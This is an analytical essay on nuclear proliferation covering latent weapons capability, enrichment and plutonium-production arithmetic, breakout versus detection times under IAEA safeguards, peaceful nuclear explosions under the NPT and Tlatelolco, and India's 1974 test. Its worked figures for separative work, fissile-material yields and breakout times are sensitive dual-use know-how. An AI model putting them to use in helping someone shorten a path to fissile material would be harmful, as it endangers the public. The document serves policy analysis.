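Jo and Gartzke built an index of latent capability from seven indicators: uranium deposits, electricity, the capacity to make nitric acid, and four kinds of specialist (metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear engineers and scientists, and experts in electronics and explosives). *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation “Danger Zone”* objects that the index measures general industrial skill rather than progress with nuclear fuel. This is a fair objection to using the index to assess civilian nuclear programmes,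 but it also shows how much of the necessary skill a country can acquire without one. Engineers will still know how to build a plant after their government dismantles one or ships its plutonium abroad.

### How much of the work is done at 5 percent

An enrichment plant separates uranium, the feed, into two streams. The product contains a larger share of uranium-235 than the feed, and the waste, known as tails, contains a smaller share. Engineers measure the effort this takes in separative work units (SWU), which do not depend on the type of machine. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) explains that the cost of an enrichment job is proportional to the number of SWU.

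The feed must contain as much uranium, and as much uranium-235, as the product and tails together. Natural uranium is 0.711 percent uranium-235. Suppose the operator leaves 0.3 percent in the tails, which is a typical choice. One kilogram of 90 percent uranium then requires

(0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.2 kg of natural uranium,

and leaves 217.2 kg of tails. To find the work, engineers assign each kilogram in each stream a value,

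V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)),

where x is the share of uranium-235. The value is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either isotope. The separative work is the total value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

V(0.90) + 217.2 × V(0.003) − 218.2 × V(0.00711) = 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 = 193 SWU.

Suppose the operator first makes ordinary reactor fuel at 5 percent and later enriches it to 90 percent. Each kilogram of 5 percent uranium takes 7.2 SWU. The second step needs 20.8 kg of it for each kilogram at 90 percent, provided that the tails from that step come out at natural grade and go back into the plant as feed. The first step therefore accounts for about 150 of the 193 SWU, or 78 percent of the work.

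*Uranium Enrichment*, published by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, explains that the effort falls as enrichment proceeds because the mass of material shrinks, even though 5 percent is much closer to 0.7 percent than to 90. Most of the work is removing uranium-238, and nine-tenths of the original mass has gone by the time the uranium reaches 5 percent.

The table repeats the same calculation for higher starting enrichments. The last two columns are for one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, which is the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. They assume a small plant with a capacity of 14,000 SWU a year.

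| Starting material | Kilograms needed per kilogram at 90% | Share of the work already done | SWU left for one significant quantity | Days at 14,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 | none | 5,360 | 140 |
| 5% uranium-235 | 20.8 | 78% | 1,200 | 31 |
| 20% uranium-235 | 4.6 | 92% | 430 | 11 |
| 60% uranium-235 | 1.5 | 98% | 110 | 3 |

The shares depend on the assumptions. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren puts the share of the work done by 5 percent enrichment at 71 percent rather than 78. He assumes enrichment to 93 percent and tails of 0.3 percent in the later step as well, which adds work at the end.

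Fuelling a power reactor for a year takes far more enrichment work than making a bomb. According to the World Nuclear Association, a typical 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor needs about 140,000 SWU a year. A plant that could fuel one such reactor could enrich enough natural uranium for 26 significant quantities a year, or one every two weeks. If it started from its own 5 percent product, it would need about three days for each. By the same arithmetic, the reactor's yearly fuel, about 20 tonnes of uranium, would be enough feed for about 35 significant quantities.

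The small plant in the table could supply only a tenth of that reactor's fuel, so it would make little commercial sense, but it could turn 5 percent uranium into a significant quantity in a month. Some countries do have plants too small to support a nuclear power industry. The World Nuclear Association puts the combined capacity of Japan's and Brazil's commercial plants in 2022 at 100,000 SWU, less than one large reactor needs. Holdren gives estimates of 60,000 to 100,000 SWU for Iran's capacity before the United States bombed its enrichment sites in June 2025. Iran's only power reactor needs about 150,000 SWU, and Russia already supplies its fuel.

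These times are minimums, because an operator would also have to reconfigure the plant for higher enrichment, would lose some material along the way, and would then have to turn the product into metal.

### Plutonium from a research reactor and a power reactor

Analysts estimate how much plutonium a reactor makes from its heat output multiplied by the number of days it runs. Producing one megawatt of heat for a day (a megawatt-day) splits about one gram of uranium and plutonium. In a reactor that uses natural uranium, slightly fewer than one new plutonium atom forms for each atom that splits, so the usual rule of thumb is about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day.

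A research reactor with a thermal output of 40 megawatts, the size of the CIRUS reactor that Canada supplied to India, would generate 10,000 megawatt-days of heat if it ran for 250 days in a year. In that time it would produce about 9 kg of plutonium, slightly more than the significant quantity of 8 kg.

A power reactor that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, because only about a third of the heat becomes electricity. In 330 days it would produce about a million megawatt-days of heat and, at the same rate, 900 kg of plutonium. A light-water reactor leaves much less plutonium in its spent fuel. It uses enriched uranium, so it has less uranium-238 per unit of heat to turn into plutonium, and operators leave the fuel in for several years, during which much of the plutonium splits and adds to the heat.

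Brittelli, Collier and Vizzini (2012) put the plutonium from boiling-water reactors, a common light-water type, at 0.6 to 0.7 percent of the fuel's initial weight, so 20 tonnes of fuel would yield 120 to 140 kg. Modern fuel stays in the reactor longer and contains closer to 1 percent, or about 200 kg. That is only about a fifth of what the rule for natural-uranium reactors predicts, but still about 25 significant quantities a year.

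A country cannot use the plutonium in spent fuel in a weapon without reprocessing the fuel. To get 8 kg of plutonium, it would have to reprocess around a tonne of spent fuel. Wohlstetter estimated in 1976 that a plant to do this might cost $75 million to $100 million.

He considered reprocessing a less formidable obstacle than enrichment, which then required plants costing billions of dollars. But Holdren, writing in May 2026, describes reprocessing as more demanding and dangerous than enrichment, and harder to conceal. Centrifuges may explain much of the difference. According to the World Nuclear Association, the older diffusion plants used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU, while modern centrifuges use about 50. A country that wanted material cheaply and quietly had good reason to choose plutonium in 1976, but would now have good reason to choose uranium instead.

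In the 1970s, parts of the nuclear industry maintained that plutonium from power reactors could not make a proper weapon, because unwanted isotopes build up in it when fuel stays in the reactor for a long time. Wohlstetter replied that these isotopes make the explosion smaller and its size less predictable, but that even a poor result would devastate a city. The IAEA sides with him in practice. It sets the same significant quantity for reactor plutonium as for the purer kind, and exempts only plutonium that is at least 80 percent plutonium-238, which reactors do not normally produce.

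### What a civilian programme leaves undone

Producing nuclear fuel and electricity does not require a weapon design, so a state that wants a weapon must still design one, make the non-nuclear parts and assemble it. Wohlstetter observed that a country could do the design work while it accumulated plutonium. Holdren cites estimates that Iran would need between a month and a year to build weapons once it had the material.

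A country also needs some way to deliver its weapons. Wohlstetter distinguished a government with a few bombs for use as a last resort from one with about 50, which might start to plan a military force around them. He expected a handful of bombs to be inflexible, vulnerable to attack and useful only for suicidal threats, and he thought a serious force would place very heavy demands on a medium-sized country. Breakout time measures how long a country would need to produce enough material for one weapon, so it is a poor guide to how soon that country could fight with nuclear weapons or deter a major power.

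The decision to build a weapon is political, and a country may be able to build one for years without deciding to. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"* cites an estimate that after China's first test in 1964, India, which was outside the NPT, was arguably only 6 to 18 months from being able to carry out its own. In 1972 India's prime minister accepted her scientists' advice to test, and India did so two years later.

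Some forecasts badly overestimated how quickly nuclear weapons would spread. Soon after the Second World War, the chemist Harold Urey predicted that half a dozen countries could have the bomb within five years. In 1960 the British writer C. P. Snow said that a dozen or more might have it within about six years. Wohlstetter, who collected these predictions, thought the forecasters had treated technical competence as though it were a decision to build the bomb. He counted only three more countries that had tested a nuclear explosive in the 22 years after Britain's first test.

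A government may prefer to stop short of building a bomb. Several scholars describe latent capability as a "virtual arsenal", with which a country can deter rivals or win concessions from them by hinting that it might build a bomb.

*The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"* proposes that countries with little nuclear technology are unlikely to be able to build a bomb, that those with a highly developed industry have already passed up many chances and probably will not start, and that the risk is greatest in between. The article presents its analysis as preliminary, and only a handful of countries have built weapons since the NPT opened for signature, so the thresholds are not precise. Past restraint could also have other causes, such as an ally's protection, which a country might lose. But the argument is a useful warning against treating every new plant as a further step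 towards a bomb.

### Coming close to a bomb within the rules

Wohlstetter made his case in a 1976 *Foreign Policy* essay, "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules", which Sokolski reprints. He argued that within about ten years many countries, including some that had promised not to make bombs, could come "within hours of a bomb without plainly violating their agreement". Inspectors look for diversion, the removal of material from peaceful use. A country that openly accumulates separated plutonium for its power reactors has not diverted anything, so inspectors would have nothing to report until the last moment.

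The danger came mainly from plans to recycle plutonium as fuel. Wohlstetter distinguished three forms in which a civilian programme might hold plutonium. Radiation protects the plutonium in spent fuel. Fresh mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium, contains it in a more concentrated form and lacks that protection, so a laboratory costing about $235,000 might be able to extract it. Plutonium stored as a pure compound needs only conversion to metal. A country could legally move from spent fuel to the more dangerous forms, and it would not need to build a reprocessing plant if it bought the mixed fuel abroad.

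Under the export rules of 1976, he wrote, a country without nuclear weapons could legally get closer to exploding a plutonium bomb than the United States had been in the spring of 1947. At that time, US bombs were in pieces in crates and the country had no skilled teams to put them together, though the world regarded it as the only nuclear power.

Suppliers themselves had contributed to this latent capability. Between mid-1968 and the spring of 1976, the United States exported 349 kg of separated plutonium, more than 40 significant quantities, to West Germany for research. It also sent West Germany 2,710 kg of highly enriched uranium, while opposing sales of the plants that could make such material.

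The most original part of Wohlstetter's argument is that a government need not want a bomb when it starts a civilian programme: "It can change its mind or it can make up its mind later." Officials assured themselves that a government that wanted a bomb would build a special reactor instead of misusing an expensive power station. Wohlstetter answered that a country that already owns the power station pays only the extra cost of getting the plutonium, and if it recycles, its electricity customers pay for the reprocessing plant too. The country can also avoid the political consequences of an open weapons programme.

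His timetable was not met, because plutonium recycling never became widespread and most countries with reactors still store their spent fuel. He had said that his projections depended on plans that governments could change, so this does not refute him. The argument now applies to fewer countries than he feared, but it also applies to uranium, since a country that makes fuel enriched to 5 percent under inspection has legally done most of the enrichment work for a bomb.

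### Breakout time against detection time

Defenders of the system reply that inspection gives warning. A country that wants a bomb must eventually take some forbidden step, such as removing material or raising the enrichment of its uranium. If inspectors notice in time, other governments can respond. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter many countries from trying, although it admits it essentially cannot measure this effect.

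Breakout time is how long a state needs, once it decides to break the rules, to obtain enough material for one weapon. Inspection can prevent a bomb only if detecting the violation and responding to it together take less time than that.

The IAEA estimates "conversion times" for turning different forms of nuclear material into finished metal weapon parts. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes 7 to 10 days if it is already metal, and one to three weeks if it is a pure compound or in fresh mixed-oxide fuel. Spent fuel takes one to three months, and uranium below 20 percent enrichment takes three to twelve months. The IAEA uses these figures to help decide how often inspectors need to visit. The estimates are deliberately pessimistic, since they assume that the country already has the necessary plants, has practised with substitute materials and has made and tested the non-nuclear parts.

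Inspection works well for a country that has spent fuel but no reprocessing plant. Such a country would first have to build the plant, secretly or openly, and would then need a month or more to process the fuel. Monthly or quarterly checks that the fuel is still in its pool would leave other governments some time to act.

For separated plutonium, by contrast, Wohlstetter was largely right. If inspectors visited once a month, a country could remove its plutonium the day after a visit and make it into metal bomb parts before the next one. Cameras and remote monitoring could shorten detection to hours, but other governments would still have only one to three weeks to agree on what had happened and what to do about it. Building the complete bomb would take longer, which gives them some extra time, but by then the plutonium might be at a site that nobody outside the country knew about.

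Enrichment plants fall in between, and their size matters a lot. Starting with uranium enriched to 5 percent, the small plant in the table would take at least a month to enrich a significant quantity, so a prompt alarm could be useful. A plant that could fuel one power reactor would take about three days, and converting the uranium to metal would take perhaps one to three more weeks. The IAEA's general estimate of three to twelve months for uranium below 20 percent looks far too long for a country with such a plant. If the stock is at 60 percent, as some of Iran's was before June 2025, even the small plant would need only three days.

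Inspectors are not guaranteed to meet the IAEA's detection goals. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* points out that the experts who proposed these goals described them as provisional guidelines for planning, and that the agency accepted them as such, not as requirements.

A country could also use a hidden plant. NPEC, the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center that Sokolski directs, notes that governments promoted light-water reactors for years on the assumption that nobody could conceal an enrichment or reprocessing plant from inspectors or spies. Centrifuges weaken that assumption because they use little electricity. On Holdren's figures, centrifuges enriching fuel for a large power reactor need only about two megawatts, and a plant a tenth of the size would need about 200 kilowatts.

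The IAEA changed its methods after finding undeclared nuclear material and activities in some countries that had accepted full safeguards. In 1997 it adopted a model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which a country gives inspectors more information and access. Where a protocol is in force, the agency can look for signs of hidden work across the whole country, and may eventually conclude that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. The protocol makes secret plants riskier, but it does not lengthen the breakout time of a declared plant with a large legal stockpile.

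Even a timely warning does little good if governments ignore it. Wohlstetter's example was India's 1974 nuclear explosion, after which the State Department made excuses for India and kept up nuclear exports. He concluded that the Indian government had been right not to take the restrictions seriously. Those restrictions were in supply agreements rather than the NPT, but he thought every customer would learn the same lesson from the American reaction.

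He proposed forbidding the stockpiles instead of watching them more closely. Countries would keep their power reactors, and suppliers would stop encouraging plutonium fuel and try to get the spent fuel back. He argued that this would cost little, because even free plutonium separation would change the price of nuclear electricity by only 1 or 2 percent. He also wanted the United States to strengthen its alliances and sell its allies better conventional weapons, so they would have less reason to want a bomb. South Korea had recently cancelled its planned purchase of a French reprocessing plant, which he took as proof that such pressure could succeed.

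## Peaceful nuclear explosions and Article V

Wohlstetter wanted governments to forbid stockpiles that inspectors could not make safe. The NPT already treats nuclear explosives for civilian use this way. In the 1960s, many engineers and officials expected to use them to dig canals and open gas fields, but the treaty prohibits non-nuclear-weapon states from owning them for any purpose. Article V instead offers these states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions.

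### Canals, harbours and gas wells

A nuclear explosive small enough to lower down a drill hole can release a great deal of energy. Fired near the surface, it throws out earth and leaves a crater, so a row of them could cut a canal. Fired deep underground, it shatters rock, which might release trapped gas or oil, and in salt it leaves a large cavity that could store fuel. Thermonuclear explosives, which get much of their energy from fusion, made these ideas look practical. Nordyke (2000), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, explains that they were expected to cut both the cost and the radioactivity for a given energy by a factor of ten.

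The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set up Project Plowshare in 1957 to develop such uses. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* lists 27 nuclear tests between December 1961 and May 1973, some with several detonations, for a total of 35. The largest crater came from Sedan in 1962, a 104-kiloton explosion in the Nevada desert that moved 12 million tons of earth. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

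No excavation project got beyond the test site. The AEC planned to blast a harbour at Cape Thompson in Alaska with five explosions, but dropped the idea in 1962. It then spent years studying a sea-level canal across Central America. *The Nuclear Testing Program* gives estimates of about 250 explosions with a combined yield of 120 megatons, and the evacuation of 16,000 square kilometres during the work and for several months afterwards. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits any nuclear explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond a country's borders, and the AEC's chairman conceded that nobody could dig such a canal in a small country without renegotiating the treaty. The excavation work ended in the early 1970s.

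Gas stimulation did better, with Gasbuggy, a 29-kiloton explosion in New Mexico in 1967, raising gas production to six to eight times the previous rate, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program*. Two more tests followed in Colorado. The gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The projected dose to customers was less than 1 percent of natural background radiation, but Nordyke doubts that the American public would have accepted any added radioactivity. By 1974 the gas tests had cost about $82 million, and the U.S. Department of Energy reports an estimate that 25 years of production would recover only 15 to 40 percent of that. Meanwhile, engineers were learning to fracture the rock with pressurised fluid. The government began winding down Plowshare in 1975 and formally ended it in 1977.

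### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union started later than the United States but carried out far more peaceful explosions, 122 between 1965 and 1988, most of them between 2 and 20 kilotons. The first, Chagan, was a 140-kiloton explosion in a dry river bed in Kazakhstan. It made a crater 408 metres across that filled with water. About a fifth of the radioactivity escaped into the air, and some of it reached Japan.

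The table groups the explosions by purpose, using Nordyke's counts and his account of the results.

| Purpose | Explosions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic sounding of the Earth's crust and mantle | 39 | Geologists still use the data |
| Storage cavities for gas condensate | 25 | Useful to the gas industry, but water leaked into many of the cavities |
| Increasing oil and gas production | 21 | Production rose, but the method never reached industrial scale |
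| Making heavy elements | 13 | Reactors probably make them better |
| Reservoirs, dams and a canal | 10 | Canal abandoned after the slopes of a test crater slumped |
| Closing runaway gas wells | 5 | Four successes and one failure |
| Other uses, including waste disposal and breaking ore | 9 | Little or no further use |

Some of these uses worked. Nuclear explosions closed the wells after every other technique available in the Soviet Union had failed, though American equipment might have closed them without one. Nordyke, a Livermore scientist, judges the overall results favourable but notes that Russia has published only a small part of the data. The programme was secret, so people living near the sites seldom knew what was happening and had no chance to object. More than 100 sites now hold buried radioactive material that someone will have to monitor indefinitely.

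The last explosion took place in September 1988. Mikhail Gorbachev suspended nuclear weapons testing the following year and applied the moratorium to peaceful explosions too. In the early 1990s a Russian company, Chetek, offered to destroy chemical weapons with underground nuclear explosions, but could not get the moratorium lifted.

### Why the object does not reveal its purpose

A nuclear explosive that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city, although the two uses favour different designs. A gas company wants an explosive that is narrow enough for a drill hole and produces little tritium, while an air force wants one that is light and sturdy. A civilian explosive might therefore be too bulky for a missile, but it would still be a working nuclear bomb that its owner could deliver by lorry or ship. An inspector who took it apart could learn how powerful it was, but not whether its owner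 would use it as a weapon.

A peaceful nuclear explosive poses a harder problem than an enrichment plant. The plant's owner still has to make a weapon out of the uranium, but a country that has a peaceful nuclear explosive has already done that work.

Weapon designers also learn from peaceful nuclear explosions, which matters even in countries that already have the bomb. The American and Soviet negotiators who began discussing a test ban in 1958 had to decide whether to exempt such explosions. Observers could forbid measuring instruments at the site, but Nordyke explains that the size of the explosion, or a chemical analysis of microscopic debris, could still confirm that a new design worked, and that only its designers would understand what they had learned.

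The American weapons laboratories considered several remedies. Each country could deposit a stock of explosives with an international body before the ban began, and use only those. The United States and the Soviet Union could use each other's explosives. Or they could let each other examine their devices. The first two options would have left engineers with old designs, when excavation needed new ones that produced much less fallout. Cleaner explosives made the civilian projects more acceptable, but developing them meant developing better weapons.

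In 1961 the United States accepted a Soviet proposal for full disclosure of the devices used in peaceful nuclear explosions, including their blueprints. The talks collapsed the following January, before anyone had to hand over blueprints. Disclosure might have worked between two countries that already had thermonuclear weapons, but it could not have reassured anyone about a country without them, because the blueprints would have shown that it had learned to build a bomb.

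It was also hard to tell peaceful tests from weapons tests. The U.S. Department of Energy describes 15 of the 27 Plowshare tests as device-development experiments, so most of them served to improve the explosive or the method of placing it rather than to try out a civilian use. In 1958 the chief Soviet delegate to a conference on peaceful nuclear energy called Plowshare a cover for weapons testing. When debris from Chagan turned up over Japan, the US government took the explosion for a weapons test that had leaked. Nordyke, who spent years studying the Soviet programme, suspects but could not be sure that several shots in a salt dome were weapons tests moved from the usual site. He suspects this because the operators fired two or three explosives at once in the same hole.

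### A service instead of a device

The NPT's drafters avoided having to judge a device's purpose by applying the bans in Articles I and II to every nuclear explosive device. In compensation, Article V promises non-nuclear-weapon states the "potential benefits" of peaceful explosions, without discrimination and under international observation. The price of the explosives is to be as low as possible, with no charge for research and development. A nuclear-weapon state would bring the device, keep control of it and set it off, and the customer would get the result, such as a canal or natural gas. A special international agreement was to set out the details, and the parties promised to start negotiating it as soon as possible after the treaty took effect.

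According to Nordyke, the United States suggested the article partly to win over reluctant countries such as India, Argentina and Brazil. But India has never joined the treaty, and Argentina and Brazil stayed out until the 1990s.

The service never operated either. The IAEA opened an office to coordinate interest in it and held five technical meetings between 1970 and 1976. The United States studied a canal across southern Thailand with the Thai government, and worked with West Germany and Egypt on a plan to channel Mediterranean water into the Qattara Depression, a desert basin below sea level. Neither project went ahead. Sokolski says no country ever applied for an explosion under Article V and no nuclear-weapon state offered one.

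### The states that kept the option open

The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, but Article 18 lets members carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, even with devices similar to those used in weapons, if they give notice and admit observers (NTI, *Treaty of Tlatelolco*). Brazil and Argentina, which wanted the right to make their own explosives, took this as permission to develop them.

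But Article 18 also requires any such explosion to comply with the rest of the treaty, including Article 5, which defines a nuclear weapon as a device that releases nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and has characteristics "appropriate for use for warlike purposes". The United States argued that every nuclear explosive has those characteristics, so Article 18 would permit nothing until someone developed an explosive that could not be used as a weapon. Brazil and Argentina could reply that this reading left the article with no practical effect, and that governments do not usually write a detailed procedure for something they have prohibited. The American argument was stronger on the physics, but the text gave some support to both sides.

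The disagreement lasted more than two decades. The parliamentary network PNND lists Brazil as ratifying the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1968 and Argentina in 1994, but Brazil did not waive the treaty's conditions for taking effect, so it was not bound until 1994 either. By then the two countries had settled the question between themselves. In a 1991 agreement they renounced all nuclear explosives for as long as peaceful and military ones could not be technically distinguished, but they did not give up the principle that peaceful explosions were legitimate.

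South Africa shows how easily a peaceful nuclear explosives programme can become a military one. In 1971 its government, then outside the NPT, approved research on nuclear explosives for mining and construction. Scientists worked on a simple design that fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, and engineers drilled test shafts in the Kalahari Desert. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered the site and pressed South Africa to abandon a planned test. The government then turned to a military deterrent and built six bombs. It dismantled them, joined the NPT in 1991 and disclosed the programme two years later.

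Historians disagree about whether South Africa's civilian aim was ever sincere. The engineering was much the same either way, because the uranium, the design work and the trained staff were all useful for the bombs. If the scientists did begin with mining in mind, South Africa fits Wohlstetter's description of a government that decides later whether to build weapons.

### How the exception closed

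The United States and the Soviet Union switched positions on peaceful nuclear explosions during the 1970s. The United States had argued for an exemption for them in 1958 but lost interest as Plowshare faded, while the Soviet Union wanted to protect its own growing programme. Their Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 limited single explosions to 150 kilotons and group explosions to a combined 1,500 kilotons. It also required observers at the larger explosions, though neither country ever carried out a peaceful explosion large enough to need them.

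When talks on a complete test ban resumed, the United States refused any exemption for peaceful explosions. A Soviet negotiator, Igor Morokhov, privately revived earlier proposals to exchange devices or open them to inspection, and added his own proposal that the two countries design and build the explosives together. The Americans paid little attention. In November 1977 Leonid Brezhnev accepted a moratorium on peaceful explosions for as long as a test ban lasted, but the talks later failed for other reasons.

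Peaceful nuclear explosions came up again when negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened in 1994. China, which had never shown any interest in them, demanded that the treaty permit them. It dropped the demand in June 1996 in return for a promise that members could reconsider the matter later. Article I of the treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion, whatever its stated purpose.

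The promise became a review clause that will be very hard to use. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VIII*, any member can ask a review conference to consider allowing underground peaceful explosions. The conference must then agree by consensus, and members must amend the treaty in a way that rules out any military benefit. The US government has said it knows of no way to rule out such benefits, and negotiators had been looking for one since 1958.

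The first such conference is due ten years after the treaty takes effect, but the treaty is not yet in force. According to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026), every country listed in the treaty's second annex must ratify it before it can take effect, and some have not. This weakens the formal prohibition. Article II of the NPT already binds non-nuclear-weapon states, but the nuclear-weapon states refrain from contained underground explosions mainly because of their own moratoria and the political backlash that ending them would bring.

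NPT members have narrowed Article V without amending it. According to *The Right to Develop Research, Production and Use of Nuclear Energy*, the 1995 Review Conference recorded that nobody had demonstrated the benefits of peaceful explosions and that they raised serious concerns about radioactivity and proliferation. The 2010 conference affirmed that members should interpret Article V in light of the test-ban treaty. The text still promises non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful explosions, but nobody expects a nuclear-weapon state to provide them.

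### Which causes mattered

Two closely connected problems, poor economics and fear of radioactivity, ended the American programme. Nordyke credits James Schlesinger, who joined the AEC in 1971, with seeing that peaceful explosions could matter economically only in large numbers, which meant many sites that might leak. Drilling only a few wells would have kept the risk small but would not have repaid the cost of developing the explosive.

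This decline began before India's test in May 1974, which India described as peaceful. The United States had already given up nuclear excavation and fired its last gas-stimulation shot, though the Soviet Union continued its program for another 14 years. The Indian test did more damage to the idea that a country without nuclear weapons could develop such explosives innocently, but Brazil and Argentina did not give up that idea until 1991.

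The Soviet programme of peaceful explosions ended mainly because Gorbachev wanted a test ban to halt weapons testing and could not credibly exempt peaceful explosions. Cost and fallout had not stopped the programme as a whole, because the state paid for the explosions and local people did not know about them and so could not oppose them.

Sokolski, like Zarate, treats Article V as a precedent for reading Article IV more strictly. The comparison has some force, because the parties later changed how they read Article V without amending it. But that change only withdrew a service that nobody was using. Conventional explosives and hydraulic fracturing could do many of the same jobs, and no non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty had to close a plant or stop supplying customers. By contrast, light-water reactors cannot run without enriched uranium, and several non-nuclear-weapon states already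 have plants that make it.

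## India's 1974 test and the meaning of "peaceful purposes"

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran in Rajasthan and announced that the explosion was peaceful. India had refused to join the NPT, so Article II did not forbid it to make nuclear explosives, and it could not claim the peaceful-use right in Article IV. Its promises were in two supply agreements from 1956, twelve years before the treaty, one with Canada and one with the United States. Both agreements limited India to "peaceful purposes" without defining the phrase.

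India took part in negotiating the NPT but did not join, partly over peaceful nuclear explosions. *NPT@50*, from the New Delhi defence institute IDSA, recounts that India regarded such explosions as part of unrestricted access to peaceful nuclear energy, while the United States warned that permitting them was dangerous. India also lacked confidence in the safeguards and wanted obligations on the nuclear powers and guarantees of its own security.

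### From an aid project to a device

Canada offered India a research reactor in March 1955 under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme for Asia. According to *Canada's Re-engagement with India* (Rubinoff, 2002), the Canadian cabinet barely discussed the offer, and Canada then pressed it on a reluctant Indian government. Ministers hoped to preempt the Soviet Union and show off Canadian engineering. They also assumed that India, which opposed nuclear weapons, would adopt a nuclear policy much like Canada's.

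Canada and India signed their agreement on 28 April 1956. According to Nonpro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would provide an NRX-type reactor, pay the external costs of designing and building it, and train Indian staff. India would provide the site, local labour and materials. The scholars Abraham and Ramana quote India's promise to use "the reactor and any products resulting from its use", which include plutonium, only for peaceful purposes.

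The reactor, at Trombay near Bombay, had a thermal output of 40 megawatts and started up in 1960. It ran on natural uranium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction in ordinary water because the water absorbs too many neutrons, so it needed heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs far fewer. The United States sold India 21 tons of heavy water under a contract of 16 March 1956, and the reactor became known as CIRUS, for Canada, India and the United States. The contract allowed India to use the heavy water only for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes".

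Neither agreement provided for inspections, and the IAEA did not yet exist. Canada had another chance to require them when India needed fuel for the reactor. In February 1960, Canada's High Commissioner set out the terms of supply in a secret letter to Prime Minister Nehru. A Canadian diplomat showed the letter to an American official that April, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records its terms. Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, and India's Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records and inspect itself. If Canada asked for an audit, the two countries would carry it out and write the report together.

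The audit would cover only plutonium from the Canadian fuel. The letter conceded that this was impossible, because India would load its own fuel into the same reactor and nobody could tell which fuel the plutonium had come from. Instead, India could set aside an equivalent amount of plutonium for Canada to buy at a fair market price.

The American official replied that Canada had no safeguards at all. The Canadian diplomat privately disliked the terms too. He explained that the head of Canada's state nuclear company had negotiated them with Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's nuclear programme, before the foreign ministry knew about it. By the time the ministry found out, Canada was too deeply involved to insist on better terms.

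India also needed trained people. Bhabha had studied at Cambridge, and Indian physicists and engineers trained in the United States and at Chalk River, Canada's main nuclear laboratory.

India then opened a reprocessing plant at Trombay in April 1964 to separate plutonium from used fuel. That November, the CIA reported that India was building another plant to turn plutonium into metal, which a bomb requires, and could have it working within a year if it hurried. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) collects this and other declassified assessments.

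Canadian experts estimated in 1968 that CIRUS could make up to 12 kg of plutonium a year. The reactor would have to run at full power for about 330 days a year to make that much, by the rule of thumb of 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. India used about 22 kg of its separated plutonium in PURNIMA, a small experimental reactor, and perhaps as much as 8 kg in the device it tested in 1974.

Bhabha said publicly in October 1964 that India could build a bomb within 18 months of deciding to. China tested its first nuclear weapon less than two weeks later. In November Lal Bahadur Shastri, who had succeeded Nehru as prime minister, told parliament that Bhabha had persuaded him of the value of nuclear devices for digging tunnels and clearing mountains. Bhabha died in 1966, and work on a device reached its final stage only under Indira Gandhi. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration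 and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) quotes the historian George Perkovich's conjecture that scientists began concentrated work on the components in spring 1972 and that Gandhi approved the final preparations that September.

India claimed a yield of 10 to 15 kilotons. Eleven days after the test, Nordyke, the Livermore specialist in peaceful explosions, provisionally accepted that range and the stated depth. He inferred from the crater that the device had gone off in hard, dry rock that engineers might want to excavate. Some later estimates put the yield at about 8 kilotons.

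### What the suppliers knew

Neither supplier had reason to be surprised that India could build a device. In May 1964 the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that India could start developing weapons if it chose, though it saw no sign of a weapons programme. The Hindu reports that the analysts noticed that India often changed the reactor's fuel, which yields purer plutonium for weapons. In October 1965 US intelligence agencies suggested that India might describe an underground test as peaceful.

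Canadian inspectors who visited Trombay in June 1968 found similar evidence and told American diplomats about it, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). The data showed that India had irradiated some fuel lightly enough to produce weapons-grade plutonium. Indian statistics on plutonium production stopped appearing around autumn 1970.

In a note to India's Atomic Energy Commission on 16 November 1970, the US government called the development of peaceful nuclear explosives "tantamount to the development of nuclear weapons". It specifically ruled out using plutonium from CIRUS in them, or anything from Tarapur, a power station with two American reactors. The full text of the note is annexed to *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments* (Sisco, 1972), a briefing by the State Department's senior official for South Asia at the time. Indian officials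 replied that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but were free to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose.

In October 1971 Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau wrote to Gandhi that if India used Canadian-supplied facilities, or plutonium produced in them, for an explosive device, Canada would have to reassess its nuclear cooperation. Gandhi answered that the two governments' obligations were mutual, that neither could change them alone, and that there was no need to interpret the agreements for a hypothetical case. She did not accept Canada's interpretation, but Canada continued to cooperate.

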